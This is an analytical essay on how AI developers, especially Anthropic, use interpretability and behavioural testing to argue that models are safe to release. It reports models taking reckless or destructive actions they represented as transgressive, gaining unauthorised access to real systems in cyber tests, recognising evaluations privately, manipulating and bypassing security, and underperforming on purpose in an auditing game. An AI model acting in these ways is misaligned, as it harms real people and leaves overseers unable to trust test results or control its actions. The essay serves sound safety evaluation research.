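Companies that build frontier models explain in their safety policies how they will assess risk before release. Li and colleagues cite the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Meta to show that evaluations are the industry's main evidence in arguments that a model is safe. Anthropic also publishes a good deal about its models' internals, so its documents show what evidence about internals contributes to these arguments.

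Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. The argument rests on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an examination of the training the company actually used, and an alignment assessment of the models. The alignment assessment is the part that uses interpretability. In its June assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model represented those actions as transgressive while taking them.

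That finding rules out the reassuring explanation that the model didn't detect that its behavior was unacceptable. Anthropic still released the model. The evidence from the model's internals changed the description of the fault, but there is little sign that it affected the decision to release the model.

Behaviour did change a risk rating soon afterwards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic had also searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own security tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. It later explained that the search had missed some transcripts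 and that a fourth incident had turned up in August.

On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. People had found these incidents by reading records of what the models did.

Interpretability is more clearly useful for choosing which transcripts people read. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of outside notes on the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, describes software that flagged training transcripts in which a feature's activity was in the top 1%. Reviewers found manipulation and bypassed security in some of them. This is a sensible way to search a large collection, but some transcripts will always be in the top 1%, so the flag can't show whether a model is safe enough to release.

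Anthropic also uses internal readings to judge how far to trust its behavioural tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, another page of the same notes, reports that these readings suggested Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural suite. For later models, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores how strongly the readings connect test awareness to something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026, on LessWrong) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached the threshold, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

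The post mainly criticises the system card for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour. Readers learn that the test results are less trustworthy, but not whether the true rate of bad behaviour is higher or lower, or by how much, so nobody can correct the results.

Outside evaluators often have less information about a model. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, examined whether Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research, using ordinary access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1, based mainly on the model's performance in one programming task and on what Anthropic told it. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

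A person still has to decide whether this evidence shows that the model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz describes such judgements as "a function of vibes" and wants Anthropic to say what biology result would have triggered its next threshold. He still agreed with most of its conclusions, including, tentatively, the low rating for misalignment. A developer can also explain away any interpretability finding unless it says beforehand which findings would stop a release.

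### Whether release should wait for understanding

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for treating interpretability as urgent in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Developers don't write a language model's rules themselves, so they have no design they can check to rule out harmful tendencies such as deception. Amodei thought it unacceptable not to know how such powerful systems work. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems by 2027, much as doctors use brain scans, and cited an experiment in which teams found a fault planted in a model, some with the help of interpretability tools.

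The statistical case for his view is strong. Suppose a fault appears in a share p of conversations, and testers see none in n independent ones. The chance of that is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting it to 5% gives

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If 10,000 test conversations show no fault, a fault could still occur in three of every 10,000 conversations, or 3,000 times a day for a service with ten million daily conversations. Further tests without a fault would lower that figure, but recognisable tests won't reveal a fault that appears only when a request doesn't look like a test. Readings of models' internals have already detected signs that models recognised a test, even when their output didn't mention it. This is probably the best evidence that such readings add something to behavioural tests.

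Supporters of behavioural testing can point to AuditBench, where varied prompting found more hidden behaviours than any tool that used activations, and to Pando, where the best-known interpretability methods gave no improvement over ten examples alone. The incidents that led Anthropic to change its risk rating were also behavioural. Nobody can yet say how a company would show that it understands a model well enough to release it, and requiring this might replace a test that works with a reassuring but unreliable interpretation of the model's mechanisms.

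Behavioural testing was easier in these experiments than it would be in Amodei's worst case. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that every model displayed its hidden behaviour in scenarios designed to bring it out, so a good prompt could always reveal it. They also mention a 2025 auditing game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, in which investigators with only black-box access could not reliably identify models that deliberately underperformed. Neither AuditBench nor Pando tested a fault that disappears whenever the model recognises an investigator.

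A developer can use internal evidence to make that kind of fault easier to detect in a model's behaviour. The developer would find a direction associated with test awareness, suppress it, and rerun the safety tests. If bad behaviour rose from 2% to 9%, the first figure was probably too low. But suppressing any direction may disturb the network, so the developer would also need to suppress random directions of the same size and check that this doesn't cause the same rise.
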